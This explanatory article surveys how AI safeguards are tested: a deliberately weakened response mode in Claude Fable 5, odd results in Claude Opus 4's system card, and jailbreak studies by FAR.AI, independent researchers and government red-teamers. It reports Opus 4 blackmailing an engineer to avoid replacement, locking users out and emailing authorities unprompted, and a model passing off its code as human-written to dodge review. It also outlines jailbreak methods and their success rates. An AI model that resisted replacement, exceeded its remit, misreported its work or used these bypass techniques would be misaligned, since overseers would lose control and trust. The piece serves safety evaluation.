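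Anthropic deliberately placed a silent limit on AI-development requests in Fable 5, and people found out by reading the system card. The card, published on June 9, 2026, runs to 319 pages and disclosed the limit on page 13, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The blogger Jonathon Ready drew attention to the passage, and criticism spread on social media within hours.

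*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves Anthropic's original wording, which the company has since replaced. The limits covered work such as building pretraining pipelines, building infrastructure to train a model across many machines, and designing AI chips. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself instead of passing them to a weaker model, but its answers would be worse because Anthropic would alter the prompt, the model's internal activity or a small number of its parameters. The company expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

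Ordinary use would probably never have revealed these limits. Models often answer hard engineering questions poorly, and a deliberately weakened answer looks much the same. An outsider would have had to suspect the limits, then compare many answers on restricted and unrestricted subjects of similar difficulty. Developers were already wary because Anthropic had quietly changed its coding tool, Claude Code, earlier in the year, and they said the changes made it worse. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, recalls those complaints and quotes the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the hidden restriction on research tools "appalling".

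By the next day Anthropic had decided to end the secrecy. Its developer account on X explained the original choice in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

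The argument about probing is reasonable, since a visible notice gives jailbreakers useful feedback. But secrecy put paying customers at risk, because they could have based their work on answers that Anthropic had deliberately made worse.

Under the new policy, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice every time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change in a list of revisions dated June 11. Developers who use the model through its programming interface get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have set another model to take over. A spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. The limit itself remains, although Willison wanted Anthropic to drop it altogether. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research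 while stopping others from doing the same.

### Oddities that Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4

A year before Fable 5, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4 that described several strange results from its own tests. In the most famous test, the model played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails showing that the company was about to replace it with another AI system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Testers also used the system prompt to instruct the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing the same values, Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs.

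Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, it strongly preferred them, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Within days, Fortune (2025) reported that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced". The article described the test as fictional, but a reader who remembered only the quoted phrase would badly overestimate the risk in a real office. The 84% rate applies to one contrived situation. Anthropic also warned that a model may act differently when it recognises that a scenario is fictional.

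The second oddity appeared when testers connected two copies of Opus 4 and told them to talk about whatever they liked. In 90 to 100% of these conversations, they soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, profuse thanks, Sanskrit or silence. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not trained the model for it. As with Bing, the length of the conversation mattered. When the copies could end the chat, they usually did so after about seven turns, before reaching the spiritual stage.

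Similar passages appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though testers had given the model a specific and sometimes harmful task. Anthropic counted how often this happened, but users had already described something like it in other Claude models. A footnote in the card links to their posts on X.

The card also shows how new tools can change a model's behaviour. Testers put Opus 4 in a situation where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it access to a command line and told it to take initiative. It sometimes locked the users out of their systems or sent bulk emails to journalists and the police, as Willison noted that May. A chatbot with no tools can only write a disapproving reply, so a conversation-only test could easily miss the same inclination. Some failures with tools are more mundane. Anthropic's 2026 card for Fable 5 and its twin Mythos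 5 lists a case in which the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

When a developer publishes its method along with a strange result, outsiders can try to reproduce the result. Anyone can open two chat windows and pass messages between copies of a model. The blackmail scenario takes more work, but the card describes its main elements, so a researcher can rebuild it, add a third option for the model and measure how far the blackmail rate falls. OpenAI's post about goblins made reproduction even easier by including a command that starts Codex without the instruction to suppress them.

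Published test results can affect how later models behave, because new models train on text from the internet. An early version of Opus 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI, probably because its training data included transcripts that Anthropic had released from an earlier study. Anthropic trained away most of this behaviour and began adding markers to its published transcripts so that developers can exclude them from training data. If a later model was trained on a lot of text about the blackmail test, repeating the test would partly measure what the model had learned about it.

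### How far to trust users' reports

Users' reports are good evidence that a behaviour exists and of roughly when it began. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's users noticed the change over a weekend, with no announcement to alert them. Such reports are much weaker evidence of how common a behaviour is, since people post the conversations that surprised them. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, early users complained that it was too "safe" and worse than the version before. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a ‘step backwards’ by disappointed early users* pointed out that they might be a vocal minority of some 800 million weekly users.

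Screenshots can make rare behaviour look common, and usually only the developer has the rest of the transcripts. Anthropic used an automated tool to screen 250,000 transcripts from early testing of Opus 4 with real users, and found signs of apparent distress in the model's replies in 1,382 of them, or 0.55%. Posted as screenshots, those 1,382 would be enough to convince almost anyone that the model was constantly miserable.

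A screenshot may also leave out what produced the reply. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that interviewed Opus 4 before its release, found that small differences in prompting could make it declare that it was a person who had been hiding the truth, or dismiss the idea that it had any experiences. If a user crops out the earlier messages, the claim to be a person looks like a spontaneous confession, when the model may only have been following a role that the user suggested, perhaps unintentionally. Asking again in several new conversations is a simple check. Early versions of Opus 4 claimed goals ranging from spreading internet memes to ending human civilisation, and the final version still occasionally stated odd goals that Anthropic judged to be one-off inventions.

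A model's behaviour can also depend on the user's settings and past conversations. Two people using GPT-5.4 on the same day could have disagreed about whether it mentioned goblins unusually often, because one of them had chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, so two people who asked the same question might not have received the same flattery. A report is therefore much easier to check if it includes the whole conversation, the date, the model's name and settings, and the number of attempts.

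Even a vague report can be worth following up. People complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and their complaints led OpenAI to start counting words.

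## Repeatable tests that outsiders run on released models

Outsiders don't have access to the answers stored on a developer's servers, so to measure how often a model does something, they have to generate answers themselves. They write a fixed list of harmful requests, choose a set of attacks, and send the combinations to several models, usually through the developers' paid APIs. They score every answer by a rule chosen in advance and stop when they reach a set budget. Because they record failures as well as successes, they can report how often an attack worked, and anyone with the same materials can repeat the test on the next model.

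An average success rate can hide whether any single attack works well, which is what an attacker would most like to know. Suppose a team tries each of ten attacks on the same 100 requests, and 30 of the 1,000 answers count as successes. The attack success rate is 3%. If all 30 successes came from one attack, it works on 30% of requests and is worth keeping. The average would be the same if each attack worked three times, but then none of them would be much use.

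FAR.AI, a research non-profit, designed its AI Security Leaderboard to find single attacks that work on most requests. The first results, announced on July 29 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), covered Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### How the leaderboard works

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half state a plainly harmful aim. The other half are narrow technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed each of those. Before attacking the models, the team put every request to them plainly, ten times each. Fable 5 helped with none of the 360, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Grok 4.5 with 15. Nearly all later successes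 therefore came from the attacks rather than from a lax policy on the subject.

FAR.AI built the attacks by breaking jailbreaks, most of them public, into 67 components, such as fictional framings, false claims of authority, encoded text and fixed follow-up messages. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

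Running all 1,500 attacks on every request would have cost too much, so the team eliminated weak ones in rounds. An attack first faced eight requests from a domain and had to succeed on four. Survivors faced 24 new requests and had to succeed on half. The team ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests, and FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 54 (75%). An attack could therefore be called universal even if it worked reliably in only one domain.

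Three automated judges, all running on a small OpenAI model, scored each answer. They checked whether the answer complied, whether it addressed the request, and whether it contained at least half of the harmful points on a checklist written for that request. An answer had to pass all three checks to count as a successful jailbreak. FAR.AI's red-teamers then labelled 600 answers by hand. Compared with those labels, the judges wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

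### What the leaderboard found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |

The judges' errors can't explain a difference this large. An attack needed 54 successes out of 72, and a false-positive rate of 2.3% would normally add one or two. The judges also missed some successes, so the true totals for Grok and Gemini are probably higher.

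On Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random attacks was universal, compared with three in four of the expert red-teamer's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from about one in 56 to nearly half. The expert didn't tailor the attacks to either model, but mainly used building blocks that had worked well before and left out the rest. Random and expert attacks did best in almost exactly the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains.

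Biology was the exception to the poor results, as random search found no universal jailbreak for it on any of the four models. When the team asked plainly for biological help, the service rejected at least 97% of requests to Gemini and about 80% of those to Grok before the model had written anything. Neither service rejected any explosives or cyber requests this way. Google and Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, had apparently put filters on biology requests and relied on refusal training for most other subjects. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, explains this difference by the order of work. Developers started with biology and concentrated their voluntary commitments on it, and a safeguard takes about a year to get ready for use.

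The biology result may look better than it should, though, because the judges missed 33% of the real successes in that domain. If they missed them evenly, an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. A biological jailbreak therefore had to be unusually good to count. Ten expert-built attacks still cleared the bar on the older Grok 4.3, but none did on Grok 4.5.

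A service can resist jailbreaks even if it rejects few plain requests at this early stage. Fable 5's service rejected every plain request in all five domains, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rejected fewer than 3% of the chemical ones. Yet no chemical jailbreak succeeded reliably on either model. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's own refusals or a later check on its answers must have stopped them.

### What the dollar figures measure

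FAR.AI's headline finding was that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold, from $58 to over $14,000, but those two figures come from different calculations.

The $58 is the average cost per jailbreak of the team's random search against Grok 4.5, which found 63. That implies a total of about $3,700, and the same calculation for Gemini gives about $5,000. The figure covers using the model for somebody who already has FAR.AI's software, but not the work of building that software. The technical report doesn't support the announcement's claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". The report counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and it lists none in biology for Grok 4.5.

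Timm and colleagues calculate, with 95% confidence, that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost at least $14,200. This is a statistical lower bound for a hypothetical attacker, not an amount anyone spent or a price at which a jailbreak was sold. The attacker tests random combinations cheaply, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred requests, and stops at the first that proves reliable. When the team found no universal jailbreak, it could not estimate how many attempts the attacker would need, so it assumed the highest rate of working attacks that its test could plausibly have missed. With 1,000 random tries, that rate would be about three in a thousand. The lower bound is the cost of searching at the assumed rate.

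A bound of this sort depends on how hard the testers looked. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many attacks and still found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled. The report gives the same $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five domains, so the figure can't show which of these two stronger models is safer. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also have that figure in biology.

An appendix to the report applies the imagined attacker's method to the weaker models as well. A jailbreak then costs between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The bound is about 70 to 140 times Grok's cost and 24 to 46 times Gemini's. The gap is still large and the models stay in the same order, but the order of the domains changes. Cyber is Grok's weakest domain in the announcement, at $24 per jailbreak, but the most expensive of its four vulnerable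 domains in the appendix, at $206, perhaps because the appendix's method discounts near-identical jailbreaks.

Finding no universal jailbreak means that none of these 1,500 attacks worked reliably in the weeks FAR.AI tried them. Each attack was a single message, sometimes with a fixed follow-up. The team excluded attacks that adapt to the model's refusals, though these attacks are often the strongest, and it gave the models no tools. It described the result as "not a certificate of safety". According to The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave estimates that a determined expert could break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks.

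AISI measures that kind of effort in expert hours. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, though AISI still broke every system it tested. This measure applies even to the strongest models, but it depends on which experts do the work.

### One jailbreak tried on many models

A simpler test runs the same attack on different models. In September 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, an independent researcher, was generating examples of AI misbehaviour to train a monitoring system and noticed that the prompt could be turned into a jailbreak. Within three hours Barton-Cooper had a reusable template that worked reliably on one model. The template remains unpublished, but every technique in it was already public. Barton-Cooper later reported it to the affected developers, with mixed success.

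The test used 179 harmful requests, covering much the same domains as FAR.AI's, on 23 models from seven providers. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1, and only a 1 counted as a success. The template worked on 84 to 100% of requests to the nine most vulnerable models. These included several open-weight models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, for which the rate was 100%. The template never worked on Anthropic's more recent Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5.

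Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the requests when Barton-Cooper made them plainly, usually adding that the information was public. It answered none of them inside the jailbreak template. A score of zero against a jailbreak therefore doesn't mean that a model refuses everything on the list. The developer may consider some of the requests acceptable, and the disguise itself may trigger the refusals.

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before answering, and Barton-Cooper tested most of them with reasoning on and off. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reasoning cut the jailbreak's success rate from 99% to 24%. For its successor, Kimi K3, the rate fell from 20% to zero, and in at least 86% of cases the model explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in its reasoning. But the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 92% to 99%, apparently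 because the model used its reasoning to work out a more detailed harmful answer. The rates for DeepSeek's models hardly changed. Reasoning helps if the model uses it to decide whether to answer, or if the developer monitors it. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 returned no text for 114 of the 179 disguised requests without reasoning and for all 179 with it, which suggests that a filter was also checking the reasoning.

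Barton-Cooper also removed parts of the template one at a time. Removing the most important part cut the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and removing another part had no effect. Training a model to recognise one part may therefore stop the jailbreak on one developer's model but not on another's.

Outsiders can also rerun an old jailbreak on a new model to test whether the developer has fixed the weakness. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) took a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 and tried it on the next major version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The new model refused every harmful request that the FAR.AI team made plainly, but complied with all of them when the team used the old jailbreak unchanged. This took about 15 minutes of work. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded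 99.6% of the time, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to help write the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

This is particularly strong evidence of a failure before release, because DeepSeek could have found the weakness by running an attack that was already circulating.

### Attacks that respond to refusals

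*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) mainly covers the attacks that FAR.AI left out. Nicola Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 using HackAgent, an open-source program in which one language model attacks another. The 7,826 harmful requests included insults, fraud and misinformation as well as weapons and hacking.

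In the adaptive attacks, the attacking model used each refusal to rewrite its request. One version, a tree search, followed several rewrites at once and dropped the weak ones. Franco also tried a single persuasive rewording with no feedback, and a set of fixed ways to disguise the request, such as encoding it. An answer that an automated scorer flagged as harmful counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed.

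Fixed disguises almost never worked, succeeding in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 17 of 46,956 on Fable 5. Tree search succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1, usually within the first two steps. Only tree search and persuasion ran in full on all three models. Their combined success rate was highest on the newest model, Fable 5.1, at 8.19%, compared with 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 2.72% on Fable 5.

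Most of the deterioration came from persuasion, which worked 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. The models also failed on different subjects. Opus 4.8 helped with phishing and ransomware in 26.7% of attempts, while Fable 5.1 never did. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, where it failed 45.6% of the time. On child safety, Fable 5.1 resisted tree search nearly twice as well as Fable 5.

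However, Franco used an older open-weight model to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one to attack Fable 5.1 some months later. Some of the apparent decline could reflect a better attacker, especially in the persuasion test, where success depends on how well the attacker writes a single message. Franco points out that a better attacker should not have made the child-safety results improve. This is a fair argument that the target changed too, but it doesn't show how much of the persuasion gap comes from that change. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle this, but Franco hasn't done it.

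Success rates also depend on whether unanswered attempts are counted. Fable 5 answered only 56% of the attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among answered attempts, the success rates for tree search are much closer together, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's advantage against tree search came from declining to reply. The rate for all attempts is still the better guide to how well the whole system protects people, because an attacker who gets no reply has failed, whether a classifier or the model was responsible.

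### What counts as a success

Franco kept every judge's verdict, so the results can be recalculated under different rules. If one judge out of five is enough to count an answer as harmful, Opus 4.8 is the weakest model, at 10.4%, with Fable 5.1 just behind at 9.9%. If all five must agree, Opus 4.8 falls to 1.4% and Fable 5.1 to 4.1%. Fable 5 is best under every rule, but the order of the other two depends on how many judges must agree. One judge, a Gemini model, rated only 20% of the flagged answers harmful, compared with 58% to 67% for the others. When it rated an answer harmless, all four other judges had to rate it harmful for the answer to count under Franco's original rule.

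In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested this problem more directly. They ran one attack with 520 harmful requests on each of two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Eight automated systems then scored the same answers, and one of the researchers labelled them all by hand. The table shows results from the hand labels and two of the eight systems, with the number of successes calculated from the published rates.

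| Who scored the answers | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher, by hand | 22 of 520 (4.2%) | 26 of 520 (5.0%) |
| HarmBench classifier | 23 of 520 (4.4%) | 10 of 520 (1.9%) |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 18 of 520 (3.5%) | 40 of 520 (7.7%) |

When different graders scored the same responses, the HarmBench classifier, an academic scoring tool, rated Llama 3 less than half as vulnerable as Llama 2, while OpenAI's tool rated it more than twice as vulnerable. The researcher found hardly any difference between the two models.

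The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 answers that the researcher had counted, and 14 of those 16 responded to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 answers that the researcher had not counted. At least 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool checks only the answer, not the request, and a refusal that mentions a bomb can look like dangerous text. A model could therefore score worse if it said more about what it was refusing to do.

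The success rate also depends on which scores count as a success. One of the eight systems rated answers from 1 to 5. Counting a 3 or higher gave a success rate of 4.6% across both models, and counting only a 5 gave 1.3%. Published research uses both thresholds. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm, while only five had developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the scoring tool.

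The researcher's labels are also an imperfect standard, because they come from one person who could check code more easily than a claim about an unfamiliar country. But they show why a tester should label at least a sample by hand, as FAR.AI did.

Older studies often judged whether a jailbreak had worked by looking for a refusal phrase or an opening such as "Sure". Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that the second method no longer works, because OpenAI trains its models to respond without supplying the dangerous part. A model asked how to make explosives might list licensed pyrotechnicians and give some safety advice, which would not count as a successful jailbreak under FAR.AI's checklist. Checking for refusals can also miss successful jailbreaks. Franco found that about a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks in a small sample began with a refusal or a warning, then gave the harmful content.

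Even a strict rule usually measures whether an answer is specific, not whether it is correct. FAR.AI's labellers were not weapons specialists, and Timm and colleagues say they didn't directly assess accuracy or uplift. Barton-Cooper did have a biologist review some of the harmful answers from Gemini and Grok. The biologist found some of the technical instructions incomplete or scientifically wrong, but judged that the answers contained extensive, usable detail on high-risk subjects.

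### Why rates from different studies can't share a ranking

Grok 4.5 was the weakest model on FAR.AI's leaderboard, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it did much better than Gemini in Barton-Cooper's test. His template worked on 34% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro without reasoning and 25% with it. On Grok 4.5, it worked only once in two runs of 179 requests. Both results can be right, because FAR.AI tried 1,500 other attacks and Grok's developer may have blocked this particular one. Barton-Cooper had found an earlier Grok model very easy to jailbreak with the same template in autumn 2025.

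FAR.AI and Franco tested Fable 5 differently, which helps explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks while Franco confirmed 620 harmful answers. FAR.AI looked for one attack that would work on three-quarters of the requests in a domain. Franco's attacking model could rewrite each request separately, and each harmful answer counted as a success. The studies also used different requests, and many of the 620 answers concerned subjects that FAR.AI didn't test, such as misinformation and discrimination. On cybersecurity, which both studies covered, tree search and persuasion together succeeded in only 0.28% of Franco's attempts on Fable 5.

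The reported success rate also depends on how many tries each request gets. An attack that works 3% of the time on a single try would succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 26% of the time.

Comparisons within a study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies. FAR.AI tested the four models with the same attacks and requests and scored them the same way, so differences in tester skill or request difficulty can't explain why two models failed and two resisted. To compare its results with Franco's, somebody would have to run both sets of attacks on the same models and score the answers by the same rule.

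Neither kind of test shows much about attacks outside its own list. Barton-Cooper's template never worked on Kimi K3 with reasoning on. But according to NIST, the British and American government institutes evaluated the same model and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits.

### How long a score lasts

F5, a security company, publishes a monthly index of how well models resist attack, with higher scores indicating better resistance. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a 16.25. A month later, F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* gave the same model 70.28 and ranked the newer Grok 4.5 last, at 45.20. Grok 4.7 was then released and ranked third, at 93.31, according to F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. A customer who had used the index to reject Grok in July or accept it in August would have needed to check again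 by the next release.

F5 doesn't explain the jump in Grok 4.3's score. The developer may have improved the safeguards around the model without changing its name, or F5 may have changed its test. Outsiders often can't tell which. Barton-Cooper saw a similar change in Grok 4. The template reliably jailbroke the model in autumn 2025, but in the later test it worked on only 11% of requests. The records of the model's reasoning from that test included references to a biological-risk flag that had not appeared before.

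Franco's results suggest that a newer version can also be worse, so a good score doesn't carry over to the next release. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major model, and a fixed method is most useful for comparing releases in this way. Its comparison of Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 found two changes that launch-week screenshots could not both have shown: the biological jailbreaks had disappeared, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall.

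Repeating somebody else's test can be difficult. FAR.AI gives its unredacted report only to governments, developers and established security researchers, and Barton-Cooper has kept the template private. They have good reason, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers as much as other testers. Models can also become unavailable. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet before Barton-Cooper could test it with reasoning switched on. But downloaded copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro will remain available for anyone to test, and the jailbreak that FAR.AI found on social media will presumably keep working on them.

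## Tests by company staff and invited teams before release

People who test a model after its launch have to guess from refusals and error notices which safeguard stopped them, while invited testers can often see which one it was. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models on July 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private red-teaming organisations had begun attacking the models on June 3. They used a special connection that behaved like the finished product but also showed how the classifiers had labelled each message. They could also read the written reasoning of the model that decides whether to block an answer.

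Inside access also lets testers attack one layer of defence at a time. OpenAI runs its own jailbreak test with the classifiers switched off, because a good classifier could hide that a new model had become easier to jailbreak. Anthropic gave AISI early versions of Mythos 5 so that the institute could measure the model's hacking ability without Fable 5's extra safeguards. Invited testers can report a weakness to the engineers, wait for a fix and try again. Many of OpenAI's outside testers return for successive launches, so they already know how its safeguards work.

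Companies can also spend far more on computing than a hobbyist can. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of tasks based on known software flaws. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% for the ordinary model, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made changes, though that last result applies only to this attack.

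### Fable 5's record before launch

Anthropic's claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 before its launch combines the results of several tests, the largest of which targeted an older model. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* quotes the company as saying that an external bug bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". According to the system card, Anthropic ran the bounty with the security company Gray Swan in two parts. In the public part, people attacked the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Vetted participants attacked Fable 5 itself in a smaller private part.

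The 1,000 hours are Anthropic's rough estimate of the work behind the about 100,000 attempts it had counted in the public part by June 5. That averages one attempt every 36 seconds, so many were presumably quick variations on the one before.

| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks |
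| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5's final cyber safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About ten days on two approaches | One working browser exploit and several simpler tasks |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Patchy blocking of borderline requests, but no completed task |
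| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final cyber safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single questions |

Anthropic's main set of tasks included exploiting a software flaw and writing ransomware. Slightly older Claude models could usually complete the tasks, so if Fable 5 failed, it was probably because a safeguard had stopped it, not because the task was too hard. Anthropic also used an automated attacker, built on a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training, to try to get models to complete the shorter tasks. It succeeded on 73% of them with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

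The bounty was less realistic because participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and a criminal might well do both. Identity checks and the short run limited how many people attacked Fable 5. One part of the safeguards has to be trained separately on each model's internal activity, so the Opus 4.8 version was similar to Fable 5's but not the same. Anthropic lists all of these caveats in the card, but readers of the launch coverage would probably not have known about them.

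The unnamed partner in the last row of the table and AISI both tested the final safeguards, but their results differed. The partner tried 30 jailbreaks that were already public, and none worked. AISI's red-teamers developed their own and within hours got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. A company that had hired only the partner could have concluded that its protection against such questions was complete.

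AISI then spent about two more days extending its jailbreak to longer tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. The model sometimes carried out several malicious steps, but AISI could not reliably get it to complete a whole task. Anthropic calls a jailbreak "universal" only if it unblocks most or all cyber tasks, so this one didn't qualify. AISI was still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model, and thought the changes might make it work on whole tasks. It also warned against using the hours it spent to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had worked in a compressed period and had to adapt its methods.

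The larger figure of "thousands of hours" also comes from Anthropic. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued when a government order forced the company to take the model offline, the total includes work by its own staff. The statement doesn't break down the hours by tester. Anthropic also wrote that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

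In February 2025 Anthropic put a demonstration of its classifiers online for a week and challenged the public to get through eight levels of forbidden questions. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, nearly four times what Anthropic later estimated for the Opus 4.8 bounty. Four of them passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak. Later that year, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a reward of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of a system the company had not yet released. That bounty concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

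### What AISI found in GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI got much further with OpenAI's model. It worked in rounds, reporting its jailbreaks and attacking again after OpenAI changed the safeguards. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long jobs such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and they didn't appear to make it worse at public hacking benchmarks.

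To its credit, OpenAI published this finding in its own system card, although it put it near the end and left it out of the six points it lists first as the most important. OpenAI says in the card that it had mitigated all the findings of the four private teams before the July launch. For AISI's jailbreaks, it says only that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific ones AISI reported. The card doesn't mention AISI confirming that the fixes held, and AISI expected further red-teaming to turn up similar jailbreaks. Most likely, OpenAI had blocked the jailbreaks it knew about, while similar ones still worked.

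OpenAI's own measurements also suggest that cyber was the weaker area. Its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological examples and 80.6% of the cyber examples in a deliberately difficult set.

A criminal would probably need more hours than AISI did, but can keep trying for months. AISI's testers knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. FAR.AI had no such feedback when it tried its 1,500 fixed attacks on the same model, and none of those was universal.

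AISI had several rounds of testing with GPT-5.6 Sol but only one unfinished round with Fable 5. OpenAI also told its private testers to count an attack as universal, at least provisionally, once it worked on several examples, which is an easier standard to meet than Anthropic's. These results therefore don't show that Fable 5 was the safer model.

A staged release gives testers a little more time. According to the bulletin *Policy Pulse* (2026), OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of government-vetted partners on June 26, the White House approved a wider release on July 8, and the public launch followed a day later. OpenAI said it would keep testing the safeguards during this limited preview.

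Even so, the version testers get may differ from the one released to the public. When AISI tested the previous model, GPT-5.5, it needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given it. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final safeguards worked. Trajectory Labs built its browser exploit against an early version of Anthropic's safeguards and needed five days to make it work against the version Anthropic launched.

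Much of this work also stays confidential. OpenAI wrote a longer internal report on its safeguards and withheld the details that might help attackers. That is reasonable, but it keeps outsiders from seeing how many rounds AISI ran or how closely its later jailbreaks resembled the earlier ones.

### How much effort AISI needs

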